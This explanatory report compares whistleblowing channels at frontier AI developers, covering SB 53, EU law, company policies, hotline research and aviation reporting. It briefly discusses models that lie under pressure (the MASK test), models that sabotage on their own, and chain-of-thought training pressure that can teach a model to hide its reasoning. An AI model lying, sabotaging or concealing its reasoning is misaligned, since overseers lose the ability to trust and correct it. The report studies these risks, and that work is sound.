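The EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, generally requires private-sector legal entities with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, regardless of how much computing they use. OpenAI's EU appendix accordingly applies in member states where the company has at least 50 employees. A developer below SB 53's revenue threshold could therefore need a channel in the EU but not in California.

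The Directive also protects many people whom SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and people who help a reporter. The Institute for Law & AI notes that protection extends to family members, which would be useful in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

California is stricter than the European Union about anonymity. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel, whereas the Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The Directive does protect an anonymous reporter who is later identified, if she meets its other conditions. It relies more on confidentiality, and generally forbids a company to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports unless she explicitly consents. SB 53 sets no rules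 on who may learn an employee's name if she gives it.

The deadlines differ too. Suppose the evaluator worked in Dublin and filed her report on 10 August 2026. The company would have to acknowledge it by 17 August and give her feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, by 17 November at the latest. In California, she might hear nothing until 10 September, but would then receive monthly updates. An anonymous reporter would benefit from both rules, because the acknowledgement would confirm that her report arrived and the updates would give her a reason to keep logging in.

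Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, a reporter had to connect her concern to another area of EU law that the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection. She can now report, for instance, that the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk failed to assess and reduce that risk as the Act requires. She needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, but she doesn't have to predict more than 50 deaths. A concern about conduct that breaches neither the AI Act nor any other law the Directive covers may fall outside it.

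Unlike SB 53, EU law also protects some public disclosures. OpenAI's appendix explains that someone may be able to go to the media if the company or authorities took no appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation. She could also report to the EU's AI Office, which had opened a whistleblowing channel by the time Ganz and Koch wrote. They suggest that Americans might use it if their own government lacked the expertise to understand their reports. However, it is doubtful that the Directive would protect someone who works in California for a Californian company.

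Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making the policy readily available, such as on the company's website (Future of Life Institute, 2025). California requires a notice of rights but not publication of the policy, so a developer that followed both would give its staff more information than if it followed only one.

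### The federal bill and preemption

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several gaps in SB 53 but would not require a reporting channel. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the sector who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum level of deaths or damage. It would also set out full remedies and void agreements that force employees into private arbitration. The bill was not yet law when AIWI wrote in January 2026.

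If Congress passed the bill, the contractor and the billing engineer would both have better protection than California gives them. But the bill would not require a company without an anonymous channel to create one. It would complement section 1107.1(e), and a company could obey both.

Other federal proposals could displace California's duty, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (validly overrides) it. Nor does it apply if it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could matter for secret government work.

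The effect of preemption would depend on its wording. A moratorium on state AI laws, which Ganz and Koch warned about, would probably suspend the channel duty, because that duty applies only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 covers every industry, so it would be more likely to survive, but it would protect much less. The billing engineer can rely on it today because skipping a step in the framework violates SB 53. If a moratorium also suspended that SB 53 rule, she would no longer be reporting a violation of the law.

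A federal transparency law might replace SB 53 rather than suspend it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has proposed a federal framework that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its safety framework or to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. The published outline doesn't include an anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. If Congress adopted something similar and overrode state laws on the same subject, employees in every state could gain protection from retaliation, but those in California could lose their right to an anonymous channel.

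## What is known about the channels at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI say their staff can report concerns anonymously, but neither has published its full reporting policy. Less is known about Meta's channel. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Google and xAI among the developers that SB 53 governs, so both probably have to offer covered employees an anonymous channel. Meta's revenue is far above the law's threshold, so it has the same duty if it has trained a large enough model.

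Most of the detail about Google DeepMind and xAI comes from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute, which published the answers without checking them. In autumn 2026, a dispute over a contract clause at Google DeepMind cast doubt on one of those answers.

### What xAI told the Future of Life Institute

The Institute published companies' answers about their reporting policies in July and November 2025. It asked who oversees the channel, what staff may report, whether they can do so anonymously, how soon they get a reply, and whether their contracts restrict them from disclosing risks. For most questions, the companies chose from a list of options.

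In July, OpenAI and xAI answered these questions and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined. In November, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered, and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, declined again. Neither published set includes answers from Meta.

Several of xAI's answers changed in those four months.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Not allowed | Allowed, with no specified technical protection |
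| Starting an investigation | Needs management's approval | Needs no approval, even if it involves senior managers |
| Recipients inside the company | HR | A manager, HR or the legal department |
| What the policy covers | Lawbreaking, safety concerns, pressure to lower safety standards, misleading claims about AI | Lawbreaking |
| Forms of retaliation it names | Dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, blacklisting, legal action | None of those listed |
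| Deadlines for replies | None | None |

The first three changes help reporters, but the next two don't. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a more cautious person may have filled in the second form. SB 53 became law between the two surveys, which could explain why xAI began to allow anonymous reports.

xAI went further in the safety framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, which it last updated on 30 December 2025. In it, xAI (2025) allows employees to report anonymously that the company isn't following the framework, and promises them protection from retaliation. It is unclear who receives these reports. If they go to HR, the recipient may struggle to judge them, since xAI said in July that its investigators had none of the listed ways of getting technical expertise.

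The December framework set some definite rules that staff could check. Before releasing a model, xAI required it to answer less than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Staff would have a clear breach to report if xAI released a model that answered 8% of the restricted questions, but not if they were alarmed that a model could lie 49% of the time on MASK and still pass.

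xAI's June 2026 framework describes the release decision more loosely (xAI, 2026). The company releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after weighing all the available evidence. Unless the framework's risk tiers have firm numbers, staff will find it harder to show a breach. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one way xAI may learn of a critical incident. It mentions anonymous channels only as something that xAI's monitoring of released models may include, alongside user feedback. xAI may still have the staff channel, which SB 53 would require in any case.

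### Google DeepMind's answers

Google DeepMind's answers in November described the most generous reporting terms of any company. It said staff could report to a board member, an ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party. It promised to acknowledge reports within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If the company missed a deadline, the reporter could go to senior leaders or a regulator. Google also said it had technical measures to protect anonymous reporters, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it didn't choose the option that added confidentiality commitments for people who give their names.

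Google told the Institute that its policy was public and pointed to its code of conduct, but added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI counts the policy as unpublished. Google and AIWI may mean different documents, since a public code can list reporting channels without including deadlines or investigation procedures.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google got 4.9 overall, just ahead of OpenAI (4.8) and Anthropic (4.7) and well ahead of Meta (2.2) and xAI (1.0). Google got only 2 for how easily people can find its policy, while OpenAI got 10. These scores are weak evidence of how good the policies are. Anthropic got 10 for the range of people its policy protects, a month before it published any policy, so the Institute must have relied partly on what companies said about themselves.

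AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, which put Google in the bottom three. It also notes that Google settled a case alleging wrongful dismissal for speaking up about research misconduct, after trying to get it thrown out. Neither the ranking nor the settlement shows how Google DeepMind handles safety reports today, and the settlement doesn't prove the allegation.

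### Meta

The Institute gave Meta a score of 8 for how easy its policy is to find, but only 2 for the range of people the policy protects. AIWI still lists Meta among the companies that haven't published their policies, perhaps because it expects more detail than Meta provides.

It is unclear who at Meta would receive a report about an unsafe model, or whether the reporter could stay anonymous. As a listed company, Meta must have an anonymous reporting channel, but that channel has to cover only accounting and auditing.

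| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented channel | Code of conduct and internal policies | A policy, with few details established | Private policy and the December 2025 framework |
| Recipient | Board member, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or outside party | Unclear | Manager, HR or legal; unclear for reports about the framework |
| Anonymity | Yes, by its own account | Required for accounting; unclear for AI safety | Yes, by its own account |
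| Full policy public, in AIWI's view | No | No | No |

### The Publish Your Policies campaign

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*.

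AIWI asks for two levels of transparency. At Level 1, a company publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects, how investigations work, how long they take and whether staff can enforce its promises. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how many people left after making a report. A company that discloses little more than the existence of a policy is at Level 0. AIWI calls on every company to reach at least Level 1.

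Of the six companies AIWI tracks, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic's covered only breaches of its RSP, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral remained at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2. AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished in late January 2026. Its campaign page showed no further publications in June, but it hadn't yet added Anthropic's policy either, so it could have missed a later one.

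Anthropic has come closest to Level 2. AIWI says the company informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review of its RSP with METR, and has committed to monitoring and reviewing how well it follows its reporting policy.

### Whether companies should publish

The best argument for publishing these policies is that outsiders can find flaws before an employee has to rely on them. Because AIWI could read OpenAI's 2024 policy, it could tell the company that the policy didn't promise updates to people who report concerns. Nobody outside xAI can check its rules this way.

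Publication also helps people who are choosing an employer. An engineer with offers from OpenAI and xAI can look up how quickly OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct. She may have to sign xAI's contract and join the company before she can find out what it promises.

Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. In July 2025, xAI said its policy "only applies to xAI employees". Even if that is true, applicants may soon be employees, and the public has an interest in whether staff can safely report a dangerous model. Anthropic gave the Institute no real reason in November, but said it expected to share more soon. One unnamed company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

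There are better reasons to keep a policy private. It may name individual staff or describe internal systems, though a company could remove those details. A company may also worry that people will hold it to a public promise, and so publish a vaguer policy than it would have written for staff alone. This is a real drawback of publishing. Google told the Institute that it promises an outcome within 90 days, whereas OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. But Google's promise may be of little use if employees can't hold the company to it.

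AIWI argues that reporting policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro already publish theirs. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

Readers still can't tell from a published policy whether managers follow it, whether investigators have enough time, or whether colleagues stop inviting a reporter to meetings. Level 2 figures would help, but they are easy to misread. Three reports in a year could mean that little went wrong or that staff were afraid to report. If four people reported and one then left, the departure rate would be 25%, but that person might have left for a better job.

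Publishing small numbers can also reveal who was involved. If a company announces that its only substantiated report of the year was about a launch, everyone at the launch review may recognise the case. The company could reduce this risk by combining several years of reports.

### The lifetime ban on criticising Google

Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that ban them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned over Google's military work, described the restriction to the BBC on 21 October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who also quit over that work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, meaning reports for which the law forbids retaliation.

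Other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and some posted a "1984" emoji, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' terms.

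Google did not change existing contracts. Staff want it to remove the clause from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. A promise not to enforce a clause is easier to withdraw than an amended contract. The change for new hires lifts the restriction only after they leave.

The dispute also casts doubt on Google's survey answers. In November 2025, Google told the Future of Life Institute that its clauses limited only public disclosure and that its agreements explicitly left staff free to report internally or to regulators. If Kirsch is right, that was untrue of his agreement. Google may have been describing its American contracts, or another document may have contained the exception. Either way, the Institute could not have found the discrepancy from the questionnaire alone.

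In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids the clause to the extent that it bars a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

But a void clause can still discourage people from reporting, because they must work out whether the law protects them. Suppose an engineer in London wants to tell a regulator that Google released a model before finishing its safety tests. The tests were voluntary, so she would probably have to argue that skipping them endangered people. Her lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the law protects her, but losing a case would cost her £200,000. Her expected loss is £20,000, and most of the benefit of her report would go to other people. A colleague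 who never consults a lawyer may read "any criticism" in the contract and stay silent.

The clause can also weaken internal reporting. An employee may wonder whether a complaint to the board counts as criticism. Even if she knows it doesn't, she has less leverage because she can't safely go public if the company ignores her. One current employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban, but said "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's lawyers may instead have copied a standard clause without much thought, but it would affect a nervous employee in much the same way.

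Kirsch says that he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Google announced its new terms less than two weeks after he and Liguori went public. The timing suggests that publicity worked better than the internal disclosure, though Google may already have been working on the new terms, perhaps because of that disclosure.

Google says it has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns", from business ethics to misconduct (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Such a channel could have handled Kirsch's complaint about his contract. It would have been less useful for the two researchers' main objection, which was to military work that Google had openly chosen to do, because an investigator might have found no breach of law or policy.

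## What research on hotlines in other industries shows

AI developers publish almost nothing about how many reports their channels receive or how the cases end, so the best evidence on whether such channels work comes from other industries. Companies whose staff report more tend to face fewer lawsuits afterwards. But when a researcher tested the hotlines of large American companies, one in five had a fault that hindered reporting.

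Most reports in this research concern workplace matters such as harassment, discrimination and theft. The research is therefore better evidence on whether people use hotlines and whether companies respond than on how well a company would judge a warning about a dangerous model.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports made to over 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the vendor whose platform Anthropic uses. The researchers couldn't read the reports or see any names, but they knew what type of problem each report concerned, how much information it contained, how often managers opened it and how the case ended.

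The study found that companies that received more internal reports went on to have less legal trouble. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version, gives the size of the effect for an increase of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system, which is roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one. The more active company had 3.9% fewer material lawsuits pending in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. The published version also found fewer and smaller government fines.

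The number of reports a hotline receives depends on how many problems a company has and on how many of them people are willing to report, so a company with more reports can have fewer problems. Suppose one company has 40 problems and its staff report a quarter of them, while another has 20 and its staff report 70%. The first company receives 10 reports and the second receives 14. Managers at the first company don't know about 30 of their problems, compared with 6 at the second, and these unreported problems are the ones likely to end in court.

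The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Good managers might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, such as hiring carefully. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*, Welch says compliance is one of the first things to go when a company is doing badly. If so, poor performance could lead to both fewer reports and more lawsuits. The researchers controlled for some differences between companies, but good management is hard to control for.

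One likely bias would instead make hotlines look harmful, because serious misconduct should produce both more reports and more lawsuits. Since Stubben and Welch found the opposite, the reports probably do some good, though perhaps less than the 20.4% figure suggests.

For AI developers, the bigger limitation is that every company in the study already had a hotline. The study compared heavily used hotlines with little-used ones, so it is weak evidence that a law requiring a channel, such as SB 53, would help if staff didn't use it. The subject matter is also very different. Human-resources issues made up 54.9% of the reports and workplace safety 8.1%. Accounting, the reason the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires these hotlines, made up 0.7%.

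An experiment could separate cause from correlation, but few companies would let a researcher switch off their hotline at random. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) instead describes a laboratory test of reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, which it describes as the usual case in practice. As its title suggests, such a system may do harm. One concern is that a hotline can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. Laboratory participants don't risk their careers, so the result is a reason to care about what happens after a report but a poor guide to the size of the problem.

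### What happened when a researcher tried the hotlines

In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested hotlines by trying the phone lines and web forms advertised by a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American companies. He also sent nearly 250 companies four questions about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. He sent the questions in random order over two months and checked for a reply to each after about two weeks.

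Twenty percent of the companies had an obstacle in at least one channel. Some phone lines were disconnected, some emails bounced, and some links led to the company's home page. One "anonymous" hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes that he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back, said she had been mistaken, and offered to take an anonymous report.

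The true rate of faults was probably higher than Soltes found. He could not test 19 of the companies, some of which put their hotline details behind a staff login, and he left out small companies, which are less likely to have a compliance department.

Companies that seemed likely to have good financial controls were more likely to have obstacles to reporting on their hotlines. Soltes suggests that fewer people may need to use these companies' hotlines, in which case a broken link could go unnoticed for a long time. A frontier AI developer could easily have this problem, because it has far fewer staff than a large retailer and may go months without a safety report. Anthropic tests its hotline periodically, which takes little effort and helps address the problem.

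In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes found that about 90% of companies answered in time once a question got through. This is encouraging, since some lawyers suspect that companies set up hotlines for legal protection and ignore the reports they receive.

The answers varied more than the response rate did. The bribery question was whether a company should let a city council member with influence over its zoning use its parking lot for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer, and 52% of those said yes. One ethics office had no objection and thought it was a good way to support the community. Another company, replying a week after the deadline, called it "definitely" a conflict of interest. Compliance staff at AI developers will probably also disagree about questions such as whether a pathogen filter that misses 10% of reworded requests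 is good enough.

Soltes could only observe whether companies replied. To limit his legal liability, he worded the questions so that no company was likely to start a costly investigation, and he sent nothing after the first message. A company can answer promptly and then investigate badly. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody adequately investigated before 2014. At least seven calls over two years pointed to the same scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

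Soltes also read what each company told staff about anonymity. In 13% of cases the company discouraged it, for instance by warning that an anonymous report might be impossible to investigate. Companies with more legal violations in the previous three years were more likely to do this, with an estimated chance of 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for one with three. A company with a bad record may want names so that it can resolve cases faster, or it may prefer not to hear from people who are afraid to give their names.

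He recommends that prosecutors call a company's hotline before giving it credit for having one. California's attorney general could do the same with the channels that SB 53 requires, although a channel that only staff can reach would be harder to test without the company's help.

### How anonymous reports fare

The most recent figures on anonymous reports come from companies that sell hotlines and benefit if people think they work. The largest set, NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. It leaves out organisations that received fewer than 10 reports that year, which could exclude some AI developers.

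At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another vendor, puts the share among its own clients' cases at 56%. The share across all reports in NAVEX's data is lower, because the largest organisations receive many reports from people who give their names. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share for each of 24 types of report, and weighting these by how common each type is gives an overall share of only about 28%.

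Anonymous reports are less likely to be substantiated. The median rate was about a third, compared with 50% for named reports. The simplest explanation is that investigators can't interview someone they can't identify. Some anonymous reporters may also be less careful because they have no reputation at stake.

Differences in what people report probably explain part of the gap in substantiation rates between anonymous and named reports. Companies substantiated 74% of reports about data privacy, and only 8% of those reports were anonymous. They substantiated 32% of discrimination reports, of which 40% were anonymous. Discrimination is harder to prove whoever reports it. Anonymity also doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because people who used web forms were more likely to stay anonymous than those who phoned (71% against 50%), yet companies substantiated more of the web reports (39% against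 33%).

However, NAVEX's method may overstate these rates for anonymous reports, because it excludes cases that a company closed for lack of information, a likely outcome for an anonymous report with no follow-up. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 30 because they are too vague, and substantiates 24 of the other 70. NAVEX's method gives a rate of 34%, although the company substantiated only 24% of the reports it received.

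At the median organisation, anonymous reporters returned to the platform in only 31% of cases, up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. NAVEX counts any return, so some of these people may have checked for news without answering a question. An investigator who needs one more fact from an anonymous reporter will therefore probably not get it. This is a good reason for reporters to include the important evidence in their first report, even though detail also makes them easier to identify.

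Investigations also typically take weeks. The median organisation took 28 days to close a typical case in 2025, a week longer than the year before, and only 11% of organisations had a typical time below 10 days. Closure times for named and anonymous reports differed by only a few days. If a researcher reported an objection to a release ten days away, only an unusually fast company would close the case before the release.

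These benchmarks also help explain why a single AI developer's figures would be hard to interpret. NAVEX's median is 1.65 reports a year for every 100 employees, or 33 a year at a company of 2,000. The category closest to a warning about an unsafe model is probably product quality and safety, which makes up 0.69% of reports. At those rates, the company would receive about one such report every four years. AI developers may well differ from the average organisation, but several years without a safety report might mean very little.

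### Two statistics about reporting internally

People who warn against internal channels often point out that about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, and that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. Together, these figures can seem to show that most people try reporting internally and suffer for it.

AIWI attributes the first figure, 75%, to the SEC in 2021. It comes from the SEC's annual report on its whistleblower programme and covers award recipients who had worked for the company they reported. The SEC counted both those who had raised the matter internally and those who understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew about it, so the share who made an internal report was probably somewhat lower.

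Everyone in this group eventually went to the SEC. The figures therefore leave out employees who gave up after being ignored. They also leave out most employees whose companies fixed the problem after the first report, since those employees had little reason to go to the SEC. The statistic is decent evidence that whistleblowers usually try the company first, but it can't show how often that works.

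The second figure has a less certain origin. In December 2025, AIWI put the share at 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC. The next month, AIWI attributed a 90% figure to Kohn and colleagues, which covers federal whistleblower laws in general. These are different sets of cases. Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints, for example, go to the Labor Department and not the SEC. Stephen Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer who leads the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit that advises people to generally avoid internal channels.

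Even if both versions are accurate, neither gives the risk of reporting internally, because most reporters go to the company first. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing: 950 tell the company first and 50 go straight to a regulator. The table keeps the risk for internal reporters at 10% and varies the risk for the other 50.

| Risk if she tells the company first | Risk if she goes straight to a regulator | Retaliation cases | Share involving internal reporters |
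|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 95 internal, 10 external | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 95 internal, 5 external | 95% |
| 10% | 2% | 95 internal, 1 external | 99% |

Reporting internally is half as risky as going to a regulator in the first row and five times as risky in the last. Internal reporters account for at least 90% of the cases in both rows.

The conclusion changes if fewer people start inside the company. If 750 of the 1,000 did so and still accounted for 90% of the cases, their risk would be three times as high as that of the others. The SEC's 75% figure leaves out everyone who reported internally and never went to the SEC, so the true share of reporters who start inside is almost certainly higher, though nobody seems to know by how much.

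An open internal report is still probably riskier than a confidential report to a regulator, because the employer may never learn about the confidential one. An anonymous hotline offers some of the same protection as long as nobody identifies the reporter. Neither statistic distinguishes people who used a hotline anonymously from those who complained to their manager in person, so they provide little evidence about the channels that AI developers offer.

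Companies' own findings don't establish how often retaliation occurs. In NAVEX's data, 1.2% of reports alleged retaliation, and companies substantiated 16% of those, compared with 45% of harassment reports. Many of the allegations may have been wrong, but a manager's motive is also hard to prove, and confirming retaliation gives the employee evidence for a lawsuit against the company.

### NASA's channel for aviation

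In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is independent of both their employers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend their licences.

The US aviation reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million.

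A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. An analyst who used to fly or control aircraft reads the report and may phone her with questions. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, keeps no copy, and removes or generalises details such as dates and names that could identify her. It adds the report to a public database and alerts the FAA or others in the industry to urgent hazards. The channel is confidential at first and anonymous later, so the analyst can ask questions while NASA still has the pilot's contact details.

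The pilot also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within 10 days, and the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with her name attached.

Some of this would carry over to AI. An outside body with technical staff could question an engineer about unfinished tests and remove the identifying details before anyone at her company read the report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels leave this protection to the discretion of the company's own case managers. The outside body could also warn other developers about a shared hazard, such as a flaw in a common evaluation that makes models look safer than they are. Developers have no commercial reason to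 share such warnings themselves, so the warnings might not reach competitors, just as United's never reached TWA.

Removing identities would work less well for frontier AI than it does in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly and maintain similar aircraft, so a report about a confusing approach to an airport could have come from many of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if a report describes a failed test of a new kind of safeguard, competitors may be able to guess the company, and the company may be able to guess who wrote it. The outside body could wait several months and combine similar reports, but by then the model might already be on the market.

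Trade secrets make reporting harder in AI than in aviation. Airlines lose little when rivals learn that a runway sign is misleading, whereas a useful report about a model may reveal how a developer trained it. A public database would have to leave out much of what makes such a report useful. A private one would need strong security, and probably a law that lets staff send it confidential material without breaching their contracts.

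The immunity would be the hardest part to copy. The FAA can offer immunity because it imposes the penalty that pilots fear. AI engineers don't need a licence and mostly fear losing their jobs, so a regulator's promise not to fine them would do little to reassure them. Companies would have to agree not to punish people for honest mistakes they report, or a law would have to forbid such punishment. NASA's system also mainly covers people's own errors and hazards in the general environment. NASA doesn't investigate individual reports and can't order anyone to delay a flight, so a similar system would suit an engineer who had forgotten to run two tests better than one whose boss had decided to skip them.

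## Whether staff at AI developers know, use and trust the channels

There is little public evidence on whether staff at AI developers know about their employers' reporting channels, use them, or expect fair treatment if they do. AIWI says many staff don't know, understand or trust the policies, but it gives no numbers. Anthropic has told a reviewer that it received no reports about one kind of risk. The most striking recent evidence on trust is OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers in autumn 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while its critics say it punished whistleblowers.

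Knowledge, use and trust don't always go together. An employee may know about a channel and never need to use it. Another may expect retaliation but report anyway because she thinks the danger is serious.

### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies, including contractors, and ran an anonymous survey. It says the interviews showed that a large share of insiders didn't know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. Its research also suggests that some staff expect a report to achieve nothing, or suspect the channel is a trap. One former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing.

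AIWI quotes two survey answers. One person was "not well-informed" about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The other expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The second answer suggests that the law can do only a limited amount to build trust, because an employee can sue over a dismissal much more easily than over being given a dull assignment or not being invited to something.

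AIWI's campaign page doesn't include how many people AIWI interviewed or surveyed, how it found them, what it asked, or what share gave each answer. "A large share" could mean 12 people out of 20 or 60 out of 100. The quotations show that some insiders feel this way, but not how many.

The people who answered probably weren't typical either. AIWI supports whistleblowers, so staff with a grievance are more likely to know about it and to reply. If, for example, 20% of a company's staff distrusted its channel and were five times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, they would make up 56% of respondents. The bias could also run the other way, since someone too nervous to ask about the policy may be too nervous to answer a survey about it.

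Staff may know more about the channels now than when AIWI wrote this account. OpenAI was then the only major developer with a published policy, so AIWI's research predates SB 53, which requires large developers to notify covered employees of their rights. A posted notice lets staff learn about the channel without asking a manager, though they may not read it.

A company could measure whether staff know about and trust its reporting channels fairly cheaply. An outside firm could ask a random sample of staff where they would report a breach of the safety policy, who would read the report, and what they think would happen to them afterwards. The first two questions have right and wrong answers, so they would test knowledge, and the third would test trust. With 200 replies, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, provided most of the people sampled answered. AIWI wants companies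 to publish evidence of this kind.

### What Anthropic told METR

One figure on the use of a channel is public. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

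This answer leaves out reports about biological-weapons evaluations or late paperwork, and any concern that an employee raised in a Slack channel. AIWI has urged Anthropic to publish such information regularly.

METR could do little to check the answer. It arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's replies to a separate list of technical questions, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. But an ordinary employee wouldn't normally know whether a colleague had filed an anonymous report.

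The same review describes a problem that apparently no one reported. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

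This probably wasn't a breach of the RSP, and perhaps nobody at Anthropic had noticed the mistake, but it came to light because an outsider asked a question. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers to the technical questions. That seems a good way to find such errors, since the people who trained the model could then correct them.

No other developer is known to have disclosed even this much.

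### What zero reports can mean

It would not be surprising for Anthropic to receive no reports in six months even if its channel worked well and the company had some problems. A company with 2,000 staff would get about 0.23 reports a year if it received them at the rate ordinary organisations receive reports about product safety. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting none in six months is about 89%. If AI staff reported ten times as often, the chance would still be 32%.

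Outsiders would learn more if the number of reports stayed at zero for longer, but they would also need to know why nobody had reported. The company may have complied with its policy, or staff may not have known about the channel, may have been afraid to use it, or may have preferred to raise problems openly. There should be other evidence for whichever explanation is true.

| Why nobody reported | What else the company should find |
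|---|---|
| It complied with its policy | Audits and outside reviews find few breaches |
| Staff didn't know about the channel | Few people in a random survey can say where to report |
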